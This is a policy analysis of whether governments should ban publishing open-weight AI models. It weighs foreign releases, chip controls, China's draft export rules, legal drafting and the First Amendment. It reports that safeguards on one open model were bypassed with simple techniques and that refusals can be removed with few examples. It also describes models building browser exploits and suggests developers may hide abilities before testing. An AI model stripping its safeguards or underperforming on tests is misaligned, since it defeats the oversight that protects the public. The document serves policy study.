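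Narrower access can change the result of the decision rule in either direction. Suppose a complete ban would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year but cost $800 million, and so would not be worthwhile. Hosted fine-tuning and a programme for researchers might recover $400 million of that cost and take $20 million to run, reducing the total to $420 million. They would also give thieves more chances to steal the weights, which could reduce the harm prevented. The ban would be worthwhile if it still prevented $450 million of harm, but not if it prevented only $400 million.

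## Whether releases from other countries defeat a ban

The cost estimates above assumed that nobody abroad publishes an equivalent model. But Chinese companies publish strong open models every few months, and a US or EU ban would not stop them. A country could therefore bear the costs of a ban while equally dangerous weights remain available online.

### The objection and the reply

Lambert argues that if the United States bans a model and China does not, people who want to misuse it can still get it easily. The ban would then restrict people who obey the law, including the defenders who need such models. The commentary *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) similarly argues that if the United States barred Chinese models, the rest of the world could still use them and American researchers would be at a disadvantage.

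MacCarthy replies that pressure on hosting sites and cloud companies would reduce the use of outlawed models even if some people still obtained them. But Lambert and MacCarthy are partly discussing different laws. A release ban stops domestic developers from publishing weights, but it does nothing about a foreign model unless the law also restricts hosting or using that model at home. MacCarthy is defending the broader law. Lambert's objection to that law is strong when applied to attackers, who will ignore it, but much weaker when applied to banks and school districts, which will obey it.

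MacCarthy's argument has some force even against attackers, because the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). Renting is much cheaper. In late November, one of Nvidia's B300 chips cost $7.19 an hour to rent (The Business Times, 2026, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). At that price, a server with eight of them would cost about $58 an hour, and $1,000 would pay for 17 hours. Most attackers would have to rent, so a duty on cloud companies to check what their customers run could stop some of them. But attackers can rent servers in countries that don't impose the duty.

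### Who publishes the strongest open models

Chinese companies publish most of the capable open-weight models. A timeline in Lambert's lecture *Open Language Models* (2026) lists ten key open-weight releases between January 2025 and August 2026. Nine were Chinese, and the other was OpenAI's gpt-oss.

In early December 2026, the strongest open model overall was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score on a general index. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December. Earlier gaps included 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek R1 and 95 for Kimi K3, so there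 is no clear trend.

Open models are further behind in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July that they trail closed models by four to seven months, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that estimate. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier, but AISI considers this weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests.

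| Source | Date | What it measured | How far open models were behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 2025 | Cyber capabilities, in internal tests | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber capabilities, on Epoch AI's index | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | General capabilities | 3 months for the best Chinese model, 6 for the best American one |

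The newer cyber figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) summarised in *The Epoch Brief* in October. It concerns GLM-5.3, a stronger model than the one AISI tested, so the gap may not have narrowed since the summer, though the tests differ too much to be sure. The task-length figure comes from Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which also gives Epoch AI's average gap in general capabilities as about four months.

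All of these figures compare open models with closed models that the public can use. Companies may have had equally strong models in private for some time before release, so the gap between open models and the best that exist is probably longer. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, and the gap could be shorter for a determined attacker who did.

### What Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do

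In July, before Moonshot published the weights, the British institute UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, ran the most careful test of Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how they gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser and asked them to build working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. But it never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious result an attacker can achieve. The best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

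The attack on AISI's simulated company network has 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and it completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so this result suggests that the model could attack small, poorly protected companies once someone had given it a way in.

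Z.AI published GLM-5.3 the following month. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found that it could build complete attacks on its own, which Claude Mythos Preview had been the first model to do, in the spring. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.AI, but US government testers also judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

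*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) gives an example. Mozilla publishes the code for a Firefox security fix before the update reaches users. With about $1,000 of computing power, GLM-5.3 worked backwards from these fixes and built attacks on six recent versions of the browser. A user only had to load a web page for the attacker to read files on the computer and steal saved passwords.

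By the end of October, Lambert (2026) was reconsidering the risk from open models. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* describes a wave of critical software flaws that month as the point when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. Lambert also reads the strain on security teams as a sign that defenders are responding, and finding a flaw is not itself an attack. Even so, it is harder to argue now than in July that foreign open models are too weak to matter.

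### How long a ban delays publication

Dangerous weights become public at the earliest release anywhere. The delay from a domestic ban is therefore

delay = max(0, F − D)

where D is the month in which a domestic developer would have published the model, and F is the month in which an equivalent model becomes public by some other route. That route could be a foreign release or a leak.

| Case | D | F | Delay |
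|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign developer publishes later | Month 3 | Month 6 | 3 months |
| Foreign developer publishes first | Month 3 | Month 2 | None |
| Thieves publish the banned model | Month 3 | Month 4 | 1 month |
| Chip shortages slow the foreign developer | Month 3 | Month 12 | 9 months |
| The foreign government also bans release, but a developer in a third country publishes | Month 3 | Month 10 | 7 months |

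An American ban would have kept Amazon's Ergo off the internet, but it would not have delayed access to equally capable weights, at least for general capabilities. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores higher and came out 27 days earlier. A ban would matter more if a leading American company wanted to publish its best model. On the figures above, foreign developers would match that model two to seven months later, so a ban could delay access to such weights by about that long at most.

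A foreign model should count as "equivalent" only if it matches the ability that makes the domestic model dangerous. A foreign model with a higher general score might still be worse at biology, or less able to run a ministry's paperwork for weeks. Releasing the domestic model would then add a new danger, and a ban would delay that danger until another developer matched the ability.

Legislators will not know the foreign release date in advance. Suppose the domestic release would come in month 3, and the foreign one is equally likely to come in month 2, 6 or 12. The ban would then cause a delay of zero, three or nine months, which averages four months. Using the average foreign date, month 6.7, would give only 3.7 months, because it counts a foreign release in month 2 as a delay of minus one month instead of zero.

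A permanent ban delays attackers' access to each new generation of models. If foreign developers always publish three months after domestic ones would have, attackers stay three months behind where they would otherwise be. Like early access for defenders, this delay is much more useful in software than in biology.

If a foreign developer releases a comparable model, a ban only delays access to that capability. A shorter delay prevents less harm and costs users less, but some costs stay the same. Suppose each month of delay prevents $100 million of expected harm and costs users $60 million, while enforcement and business lost to foreign developers cost $150 million regardless of the delay. A nine-month delay then produces a net gain of $210 million ($900 million minus $540 million and $150 million), but a three-month delay produces a net loss of $30 million ($300 million minus $180 million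 and $150 million). The ban is worthwhile only if the delay exceeds 3.75 months, so in this example foreign releases could defeat it without reducing the delay to zero.

### Chips and distillation

The United States can also lengthen the delay by slowing foreign developers. Practitioners quoted in Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of a July conference in Shanghai, said that Chinese companies still train their best models largely on advanced foreign chips, which they use through partners in other countries. They described Huawei's chips as roughly two generations behind. An American rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for this kind of overseas access to large amounts of computing power.

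People familiar with the companies told Reuters, in a story carried by The Business Times, that Moonshot usually publishes a major model every six months but expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. They said Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November. One source said that American companies' defences against distillation had held it up, and that the new chip rule could delay it until early 2027 or later. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* also reports that Chinese developers face pressure from both.

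These limits would not delay publication if American developers remained free to publish. In the table's chip case, the foreign release moves from month 6 to month 12, but without a domestic ban the weights are still public in month 3. With the ban, the slower foreign release increases the delay in publication from three months to nine. Estimates of either policy alone will therefore understate what chip controls and a release ban could achieve together.

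The effect of the chip restrictions could be smaller than the companies fear. On 23 November, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says matches models three or four times its size. If better methods keep reducing the computing power a strong model needs, the same shortage of chips will cause less delay. The restrictions also give Chinese companies a reason to keep releasing open weights. Webster notes that they lack the chips to serve all their users while training new models, and open release lets other companies do the serving.

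### China's draft export rules

China may itself restrict the release of its best models. On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and its science ministry published Announcement No. 48, a draft that would add 40 technologies to China's export control list. Twenty-three of them concern AI. The government would prohibit exports of some and require a licence for others.

A large language model would need a licence if it met any one of three conditions:

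- it took at least 10^26 operations to train
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- its capabilities rank among the top ten in the world

Other entries depend on training data and use. China would ban exports of models trained on what it classes as "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data", whatever their size. Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* that China would also ban exports of high-performing agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

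The draft does not cover ordinary online services or technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. A user in Brazil could keep using a restricted Chinese model through an app, but the rules would apply to a Brazilian company that wanted a copy of an unpublished model for its own servers. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains this as a distinction between using a service and receiving the technology behind it.

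The draft's exclusion for public technology would exempt Kimi K3's weights, which have been public since July, even though the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and is well over the size limit. The magazine Nanfengchuang reached the same conclusion and applied the limits to three other models. The last row of the table adds Z.AI's unreleased GLM-5.5.

| Model | Parameters | Already public? | Effect of the draft |
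|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Yes | Over the limit, but excluded |
| Qwen3.8-Max, open version | More than 2 trillion | Yes | Over the limit, but excluded |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | Yes | Under the size limit but in the top ten, and excluded |
| ERNIE 5.0 | More than 2 trillion | No | Needs a licence |
| GLM-5.5 | About 3 trillion | No | Needs a licence if publishing counts as exporting |

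How far the rules restrict new open models depends on whether publishing weights counts as exporting them. If it does, the government can stop any leading open model before release; otherwise, a company could publish a new model without a licence, and the rules would then exclude that model because it is public. The announcement lists licensing Chinese technology for use abroad among the exports that companies must register, and an open licence arguably does that. But the registration form has fields for the recipient and the destination country, which suit a sale to a named buyer better than a file that anyone can download.

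Early practice suggests that publishing a model counts as an export. Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day of the announcement, and must keep doing so until the revised list takes effect. On 22 October, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and obtained rights to release models openly and license them overseas. Neither company immediately confirmed this to Reuters.

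The registration requirement has not stopped strong releases so far. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro 19 days after it began. Public comment on the draft closed on 15 November, and the licence requirement for models above the three limits will apply only once the final list takes effect. According to The Straits Times, the proposal suggests that Beijing wants it known that it could cut off open models, though it is not doing so now.

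An American ban would achieve much more if the Chinese government refused licences for the country's top models. According to Mozilla, the four highest-ranked models on 1 September were closed and the next four were open. A bar on publishing top-ten models would have covered the Chinese models among those next four, and in future, similarly capable open models would not appear until a weaker developer or another country caught up. If the Chinese government granted every licence, the rules would cause little delay.

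The revision's stated purpose gives an American legislature little reason to count on China refusing export licenses. The Ministry of Commerce calls the revision routine management of technology trade, aimed at no particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*. Nanfengchuang traces it partly to Manus, a Chinese AI agent company that moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta before the Chinese government blocked the deal. The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code. But its published conditions don't cover whether a model has a particular safety disposition or whether fine-tuning can remove it, so a licensed model could go online with safeguards as weak as GLM-5.3's.

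### Prospects for joint limits

Bans in two countries can cause a longer delay together than the sum of the delays each would cause alone. Suppose again that an American developer would publish in month 3, a Chinese one in month 6 and one in a third country in month 10. An American ban alone would delay the first release by three months, and a Chinese ban alone would not delay it at all, because the American model would already be public. Both bans together would delay it by seven months. Each government therefore has a reason to make its own ban depend on the other's, and Lambert may be right that only a global agreement could hold back open models for long.

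China has good reasons to keep publishing open-weight models. It has fewer advanced chips than the United States, so it releases models for developers around the world to improve, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models*. Webster adds that open releases bring Chinese companies attention and investment, and put pressure on their American rivals' prices. At the July conference in Shanghai, leaders of Chinese laboratories told the Asia Society's delegates that the government was not pressing them to close their models.

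In his speech there, Xi Jinping encouraged open source but also called for greater awareness of risk and better safeguards against loss of control. Webster concludes that the government has not decided how to balance these aims. It could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, so the release of Kimi K3 implies that officials considered the risk acceptable. Webster thinks that cyber threats to China's own interests could change their minds, but doubts that fear of dissidents will, because the state already monitors the internet closely. Trivium China (2026), a research firm, expects more emphasis on safety and perhaps stronger controls on new open models.

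GLM-5.3 can build attacks on software that people use everywhere, which gives the American and Chinese governments at least one common interest. An attack on Chinese hospitals or banks with a Chinese open model might do more to bring about an agreement between them than American persuasion.

Xi and President Trump met in Beijing in May 2026 and in Washington in September (China Briefing, *China Technology Export Controls*, 2026). The July commentary on Kimi K3 mentions progress in discussions about AI safety, and China launched a World AI Cooperation Organization the same month. But whatever the leaders discussed in the autumn did not stop Moonshot from publishing K3.1 Pro in November or Amazon from publishing Ergo in December. The commentary warns that an American crackdown on Chinese models could undo this progress. The new chip rule creates a similar problem, because it slows Chinese releases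 while making China more dependent on the benefits of openness.

A joint limit on publishing would be easier to verify than a limit on training. Governments might need to inspect data centres to detect a secret training run, but anyone can see that weights have appeared on a public site. If one side broke the agreement, the other would soon find out and could let its own developers publish again.

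The difficult part is agreeing in advance which models are over the limit. Outsiders can do some of the testing without the weights. The British and American institutes published their results on Kimi K3 a week after Moonshot launched it as a hosted service, and several days before the planned release of its weights. However, the hosting arrangements limited them to a few tests, and they could not fine-tune the model to see how much more an attacker might get from it. An agreement would need a period of hosted access before every release, a shared set of tests, and a way to test fine-tuned versions without giving the weights to a rival government. The developer could fine-tune the model on its own machines while foreign testers chose the data and checked the results, though the testers would need to confirm that they were testing the right model.

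Leaks would be harder to deal with. A government that wanted to break the agreement could publish a model anonymously and blame thieves. Even if a fingerprint in the weights identified the model, it would not show who leaked it. The agreement would therefore need security standards for the companies that hold the weights, so that the other parties could at least hold a government responsible for poor protection. It would also have to bring in other countries over time, because in the example above, the third country's developer ends the delay in month 10 even if China and the United States both comply.

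### One foreign copy, or widespread use

If one person with an altered copy can cause a catastrophe, a single foreign release may defeat a domestic ban. The ban's value then depends on what defenders can do before that release. Three months might be enough for Mozilla to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users, which would prevent the attack on Firefox. In biology, defenders would need years, and a delay that long is unrealistic without an agreement that covers every country able to train such a model.

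Foreign releases weaken a ban meant to prevent coups, because a group could remove the refusals from a foreign open model and run it on rented or government machines. The domestic rules that MacCarthy favours for cloud companies and government agencies would still have some value during the months when the group is preparing, because they could expose it or slow it down. They would be much less useful once the group takes power, because it would then control the people who enforce them.

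Diffuse harm depends on what most organisations in a country use, and their government can regulate that wherever the models come from. Suppose open models, foreign and domestic, do 40% of a country's AI work, and a quarter of that work goes to copies that have lost the mandated disposition. Altered copies then do 10% of all AI work. If the government bans domestic publication and everyone switches to foreign open models but uses altered copies as often as before, the figure stays at 10%. If it instead requires hosts and businesses to check every model they use, and the rule brings four-fifths of the altered work back into compliance, the figure falls to 2%.

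Foreign releases make a ban on publication a poor way to control diffuse harm, but rules on use can still control most of it. These rules apply equally to a model from Moonshot and one from Amazon. Foreign competition may still put pressure on them if the mandated disposition slows work down, because firms that compete with foreign users of unrestricted models would soon ask for an exemption.

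## Writing the rule and its legal limits

A legislature that wants to ban open-weight release of its country's strongest models needs a rule that courts and companies can apply. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks what such a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it, and much of the answer depends on how the law defines its terms.

### The forbidden act

"Release" is too vague for a statute. The developer of Heron, the imaginary model that lets 10 people run an office of 200, could post the weights publicly, send them to some partners, or sell access through a website. Only the first two could put copies beyond anyone's control. A ban could therefore define release as giving a copy of the weights to anyone who has not agreed, by name, to keep it secure and not pass it on.

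| What someone does | Under this definition |
|---|---|
| Posts Heron's weights for anyone to download | Forbidden |
| Sends them to 200 partners who have no duty to protect them | Forbidden |
| Delivers a copy to a hospital group that accepts inspections | Allowed |
| Sells access to Heron through a service | Allowed |
| Posts a small file that turns a public model into Heron's equal | Forbidden |
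| Publishes a paper on how the developer trained Heron | Allowed |

People who fine-tune a public model often share only their changes to it, in a small file. A law that covered only complete sets of weights would not apply to that file.

The ban should apply to the developer and anyone else who knowingly publishes restricted weights, including an employee or a thief. Hosting sites receive too many uploads to test each one, so they should have a lighter duty, such as removing a model within a day of an official notice and blocking the same file from then on. A slightly altered copy would get past the block, so officials would have to send another notice.

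Testing has to come before the first publication, and an approval should expire if the developer does not use it. If Heron passes in January and its developer publishes it in December, attackers will have had eleven months to develop better tools that the testers never tried. A 90-day limit would keep the test result reasonably current.

### Altered models and copies already public

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a company that modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. For Heron, that threshold would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. Removing a model's refusals can take as few as 64 examples, so hardly anyone who made a model more dangerous would reach it. A release ban should therefore depend on what the altered model can do rather than on how much compute was used to alter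 it.

If testers removed a model's refusals before approving it, they have already considered a later version that differs only in lacking them. The law can leave such versions alone, so officials don't have to track down thousands of them. But a company should need its own approval if it adds abilities that take an approved model past the threshold, for example by training it from 160 to 164 on a capabilities index when the threshold is 162.5.

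Merging models raises the same problem and is harder to police. A hobbyist can combine the weights of two approved models, one good at planning and one at long paperwork, and get a model that exceeds the rule's capability threshold. The hobbyist cannot afford the full test, which simulates a government office for a month. The regulator could provide a cheap screening test and require the full test only when the merged model clearly outperforms both of the original models.

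Making it a crime to possess weights that are already public would turn hospitals and universities that obtained them lawfully into offenders. The US Constitution also forbids punishing a developer for a publication that was legal at the time. The law could still require large hosts to stop serving models whose weights are already public. It should also take effect quickly, because a long gap between passage and enforcement would encourage developers to publish before the ban applies.

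### Exemptions, penalties and an end date

This definition already permits private copies for vetted researchers and hospitals, and a compute floor can exempt small models. Armed forces and intelligence agencies will also ask for an exemption. They may need copies of restricted weights, but the law should not also excuse them from the mandated disposition, because that would exempt some of the people best placed to carry out a coup.

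A fine deters a company only if the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it exceeds what the company gains. Suppose publishing Heron would bring its developer $500 million in new business. If the developer posts the weights under its own name, the regulator will certainly find out, and any fine above $500 million is enough. If the developer leaks them anonymously and the regulator has a 20% chance of proving it, the fine has to exceed $2.5 billion, which the company may not have. The law therefore also needs penalties for poor security, which a regulator can prove without knowing who leaked the file, and personal liability for executives who arrange a leak.

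Daily fines, like the $1 million a day in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, suit hosted models better than open-weight ones. A company that hosts its model can stop the fine by switching off the service, but a company that has published weights cannot undo the violation, so a court would have to decide when the fine stops.

The ban should end in one of two ways. A developer could get an exemption for its own model by proving that the disposition is durable, under the conditions described earlier. Or the whole ban could lapse after, say, three years unless the legislature renewed it based on new evidence.

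Drafters might add a third route for a model whose dangerous ability is already available in foreign weights. The exception would have to exclude weights published by the developer's own foreign affiliate. The right rule is less clear if thieves publish Heron itself. Lifting the ban on Heron would reward its developer for poor security, but keeping the ban would burden law-abiding users while attackers use the stolen copy. The best compromise may be to lift the ban and fine the developer for the leak.

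### Export controls as the nearest authority

No US statute forbids publishing the weights of a capable model, so an administration that wanted to act quickly would probably use export controls. The Commerce Department has already applied them to hosted models. On 12 June 2026, it told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

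The dispute was about a jailbreak. David Sacks said it made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak or pull the model. Anthropic said the technique was narrow and had exposed a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

The government lifted the licence requirement in stages. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that a second letter, dated 26 June, exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos. A third letter on 30 June ended the requirement for both Mythos and Fable, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

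No court ruled on the directive. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn it but dropped the case once access returned, as the company's law firm notes in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (Spencer Fane, 2026).

The directive's legal basis was doubtful. Commerce relied partly on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology, and partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide. Commerce had also said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under the controls, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

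These doubts mostly concern hosted models, whose users never receive the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that giving someone access to the weights probably counts as releasing technology, and Rozenshtein calls weights the cleanest fit for these controls. An order barring Heron's developer from sending the weights to a foreign company would therefore be easier to defend legally than the June directive.

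An order against publishing the weights would face a different obstacle, because export rules generally do not apply to publicly available software and technology. Once Heron is online, the rules arguably no longer cover it. The government could reply that the upload is itself an export and needs a licence before the weights become public. Commerce could settle the argument by amending the exclusion for public material. It has done so before, and still controls some encryption software and some files for making gun parts even after someone has posted them online.

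The only rule that ever put model weights on the US control list exempted published weights. In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule required licences to export the weights of closed models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, unless they were less powerful than the best open model. A company could therefore have avoided the licence requirement by publishing its model's weights.

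The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. The rule now restrains nobody, but sources disagree about its status. Harvard Law Review describes it as rescinded, while Mayer Brown describes it as a rule that the government has chosen not to enforce.

In an earlier analysis in Just Security, Khawam and Tim Schnabel argued that export law suits AI systems badly because it was built for separate transfers of fixed information between known parties, while AI systems produce endless new outputs for users who may be anonymous. Their argument helps to identify the chokepoints where Khawam thinks export controls can still work. A file of weights is fixed information, but a public download has no known recipient, so the controls should work well when a developer sends weights to a foreign affiliate, customer or data centre, and poorly once anyone can download them.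 After that, officials can still restrict chips and put pressure on large hosts.

Export controls are also poorly suited to some of the harms in question. According to a Just Security commentary on software export bans, requiring export licenses for open models would force developers to check each user's identity, which would end open access, and would do little about domestic misuse. A person in the United States planning a poisoning, or an American official planning a coup, could get the model without any export.

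Congress would therefore have to pass a new law. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) reaches the same conclusion from the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly before an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance. Mayer Brown suggests that, in the meantime, Commerce could publish a control in a holding category it keeps for newly controlled items. Every developer would then know which technical features trigger the control, which none of them knew in June.

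### Whether weights are speech

A statute would still have to comply with the First Amendment, which forbids Congress from abridging the freedom of speech. The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the US government required a licence to export encryption software.

Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle along with a paper about it. A federal court held in 1996 that the source code, the version programmers write and read, was speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit agreed that the government's licensing scheme was unconstitutional, but its ruling did not cover object code, the version a computer runs. The 1999 decision is not binding, because the court withdrew it to rehear the case and the government then relaxed the rules.

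In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), law professor Peter Junger wanted to post encryption programs on a website for a course. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that courts should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit upheld an order that stopped a magazine from posting a program for breaking the copy protection on DVDs. The court reasoned that the program was partly expressive but that the order targeted its function. *Corley* is the most useful precedent for a release ban because it allowed a court to keep a working program off the internet.

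Mark and Scher think weights probably fall outside the First Amendment because, like object code, they instruct a machine and nobody uses them to explain an idea to another person. An essay in Lawfare makes the same distinction between weights and source code. But if weights resemble object code, the government may find it harder to restrict them under export rules, because those rules, as Harvard Law Review notes, do not treat giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export.

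*AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) argues that the First Amendment protects what AI models produce, because Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source and because developers exercise editorial judgment when they choose training data, alignment objectives and guardrails. Researchers also learn from the weights themselves, for instance by finding the internal pattern that controls refusals, but that alone does not make weights speech, any more than a rock is speech because a geologist learns from it. The right to receive information is a stronger argument, but a release ban leaves people free to use the same model through a service.

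If weights are speech, the outcome depends on how closely a court examines the law. A law that restricts speech because of its content must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws meet that test. A content-neutral law needs only a substantial connection to an important interest. Mark and Scher expect rules for approving models to be partly content-based and partly content-neutral, because testing whether a model helps with bioweapons involves judging what its text is about.

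Barthold's argument is stronger against the mandate than against the ban. A law that tells developers which requests their models must refuse comes very close to dictating editorial policy, while a law that bars models above a level of ability, measured with the refusals removed, dictates much less. A coup threshold based on how many people a model can replace would be easier to defend than one based on its answers about coups, because it measures the work a model can do rather than the opinions it expresses.

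The form of the ban also matters, because courts are most hostile to prior restraints, which stop speech before it happens. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers publish a secret history of the Vietnam War because the government had not justified stopping them. The opinion Mark and Scher rely on required damage that was direct, immediate and irreparable. In 1979, a district court did block a magazine article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

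Licensing is also a prior restraint, but courts tolerate it if it has safeguards. Mark and Scher review cases that require clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a judge, and that the government bear the burden of justifying a refusal. They think a licensing scheme for AI models could survive, while an outright prohibition would come dangerously close to the kind of restraint that courts presume unlawful. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) concludes that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections even though nobody knows yet whether weights are speech. This is good advice because the protections add little work for a regulator, and without them one adverse ruling could strike down the whole system after developers had spent years adjusting to it.

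A prompt decision is the hardest safeguard to provide. If the regulator misses its deadline, automatic approval could put a dangerous model online for good, while automatic refusal would let officials ban a model by doing nothing. To avoid both outcomes, the rule could follow *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case in which the Supreme Court held that a film censor must either license a film within a short fixed period or go to court to stop it. An AI regulator could have 60 days to approve Heron or ask a judge to block it, and the weights would stay private until the judge ruled.

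This arrangement puts the burden of proof on the government in court, which conflicts with proposals to make developers prove that their models are safe. The split burden suggested earlier would help because the government would first have to show that people can remove the disposition from similar models.

The government would also need evidence of harm. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher think that a ban aimed at biological weapons could rely on that case, but that some courts may find loss of control too abstract. A ban justified by gradual disempowerment would be the hardest to defend. Preventing a coup is a compelling interest, but the government would have to show that public weights make one more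 likely, and it has little evidence so far.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act already regulates open-weight models, but it does not ban them. A provider does not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on its general-purpose model if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The provider still has to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

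These exemptions do not apply if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 training operations. The earlier example's 100-billion-parameter model, at 1.2 × 10^25, would be just over that threshold. The exemptions exist because releasing a model openly already reveals much of what the paperwork would contain. But publishing the weights does not show regulators whether the model can help someone attack a power station, so this reason does not extend to safety testing.

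Providers of systemic-risk models, open or closed, must assess and reduce the risks, carry out adversarial testing and report serious incidents. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*). Under Article 93, it can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that fails to comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

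The Commission can therefore act against a particular open-weight model, but probably too late to matter much. Providers must notify it when a model reaches the compute threshold, often before release, but they do not need its permission to publish. If the Commission asks for the weights to be withdrawn after release, the developer can delete its own page but not the copies that others have downloaded. Özcan and colleagues, writing just before the first of these duties took effect, judged that existing frameworks were not equipped for models that nobody can recall. A European release ban would need the power to hold a model back until testing is complete, which the Act does not provide.

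### How the rule could fail

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about two weeks somebody had posted them for anyone to download. A regulator that waits for weights to appear on a public site will learn of a leak at the same time as attackers. The clearest early sign would be an anonymous service whose answers closely match those of a restricted model. Other signs are unexplained transfers of very large files from a developer's servers and a growing number of institutions with private copies.

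If developers are not aiming to score just under the threshold, about as many models should score slightly below it as slightly above. If nine models scored within a point of the threshold, and each was equally likely to fall on either side, the chance of all nine falling below it would be 1 in 512. The regulator should count every model it tests, including those that stay private, because the ban will keep models above the threshold from being published. It should also retest models after release. If fine-tuning raises an approved model's score by several points within weeks, its developer may have suppressed the ability before the test.

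**Developers moving abroad.** A company could train Heron in California, send the weights to a subsidiary in a country without a ban, and publish them there. Export controls suit this transfer well because it has a known sender and recipient. But export controls cannot stop researchers from leaving and training the next model elsewhere. Signs of these moves would include new foreign subsidiaries that employ few people but own valuable models, and research teams that relocate together.

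Foreign developers also use American restrictions to win customers. The day after the June directive, Z.AI released GLM-5.2 and promoted it as a model that any company could download and run regardless of borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser call this and two other launches responses to the directive. Z.AI could not have trained the model in a day, so the directive could have affected only the timing and marketing of the release. But a release ban would let foreign competitors make the same sales pitch for as long as the ban lasted.

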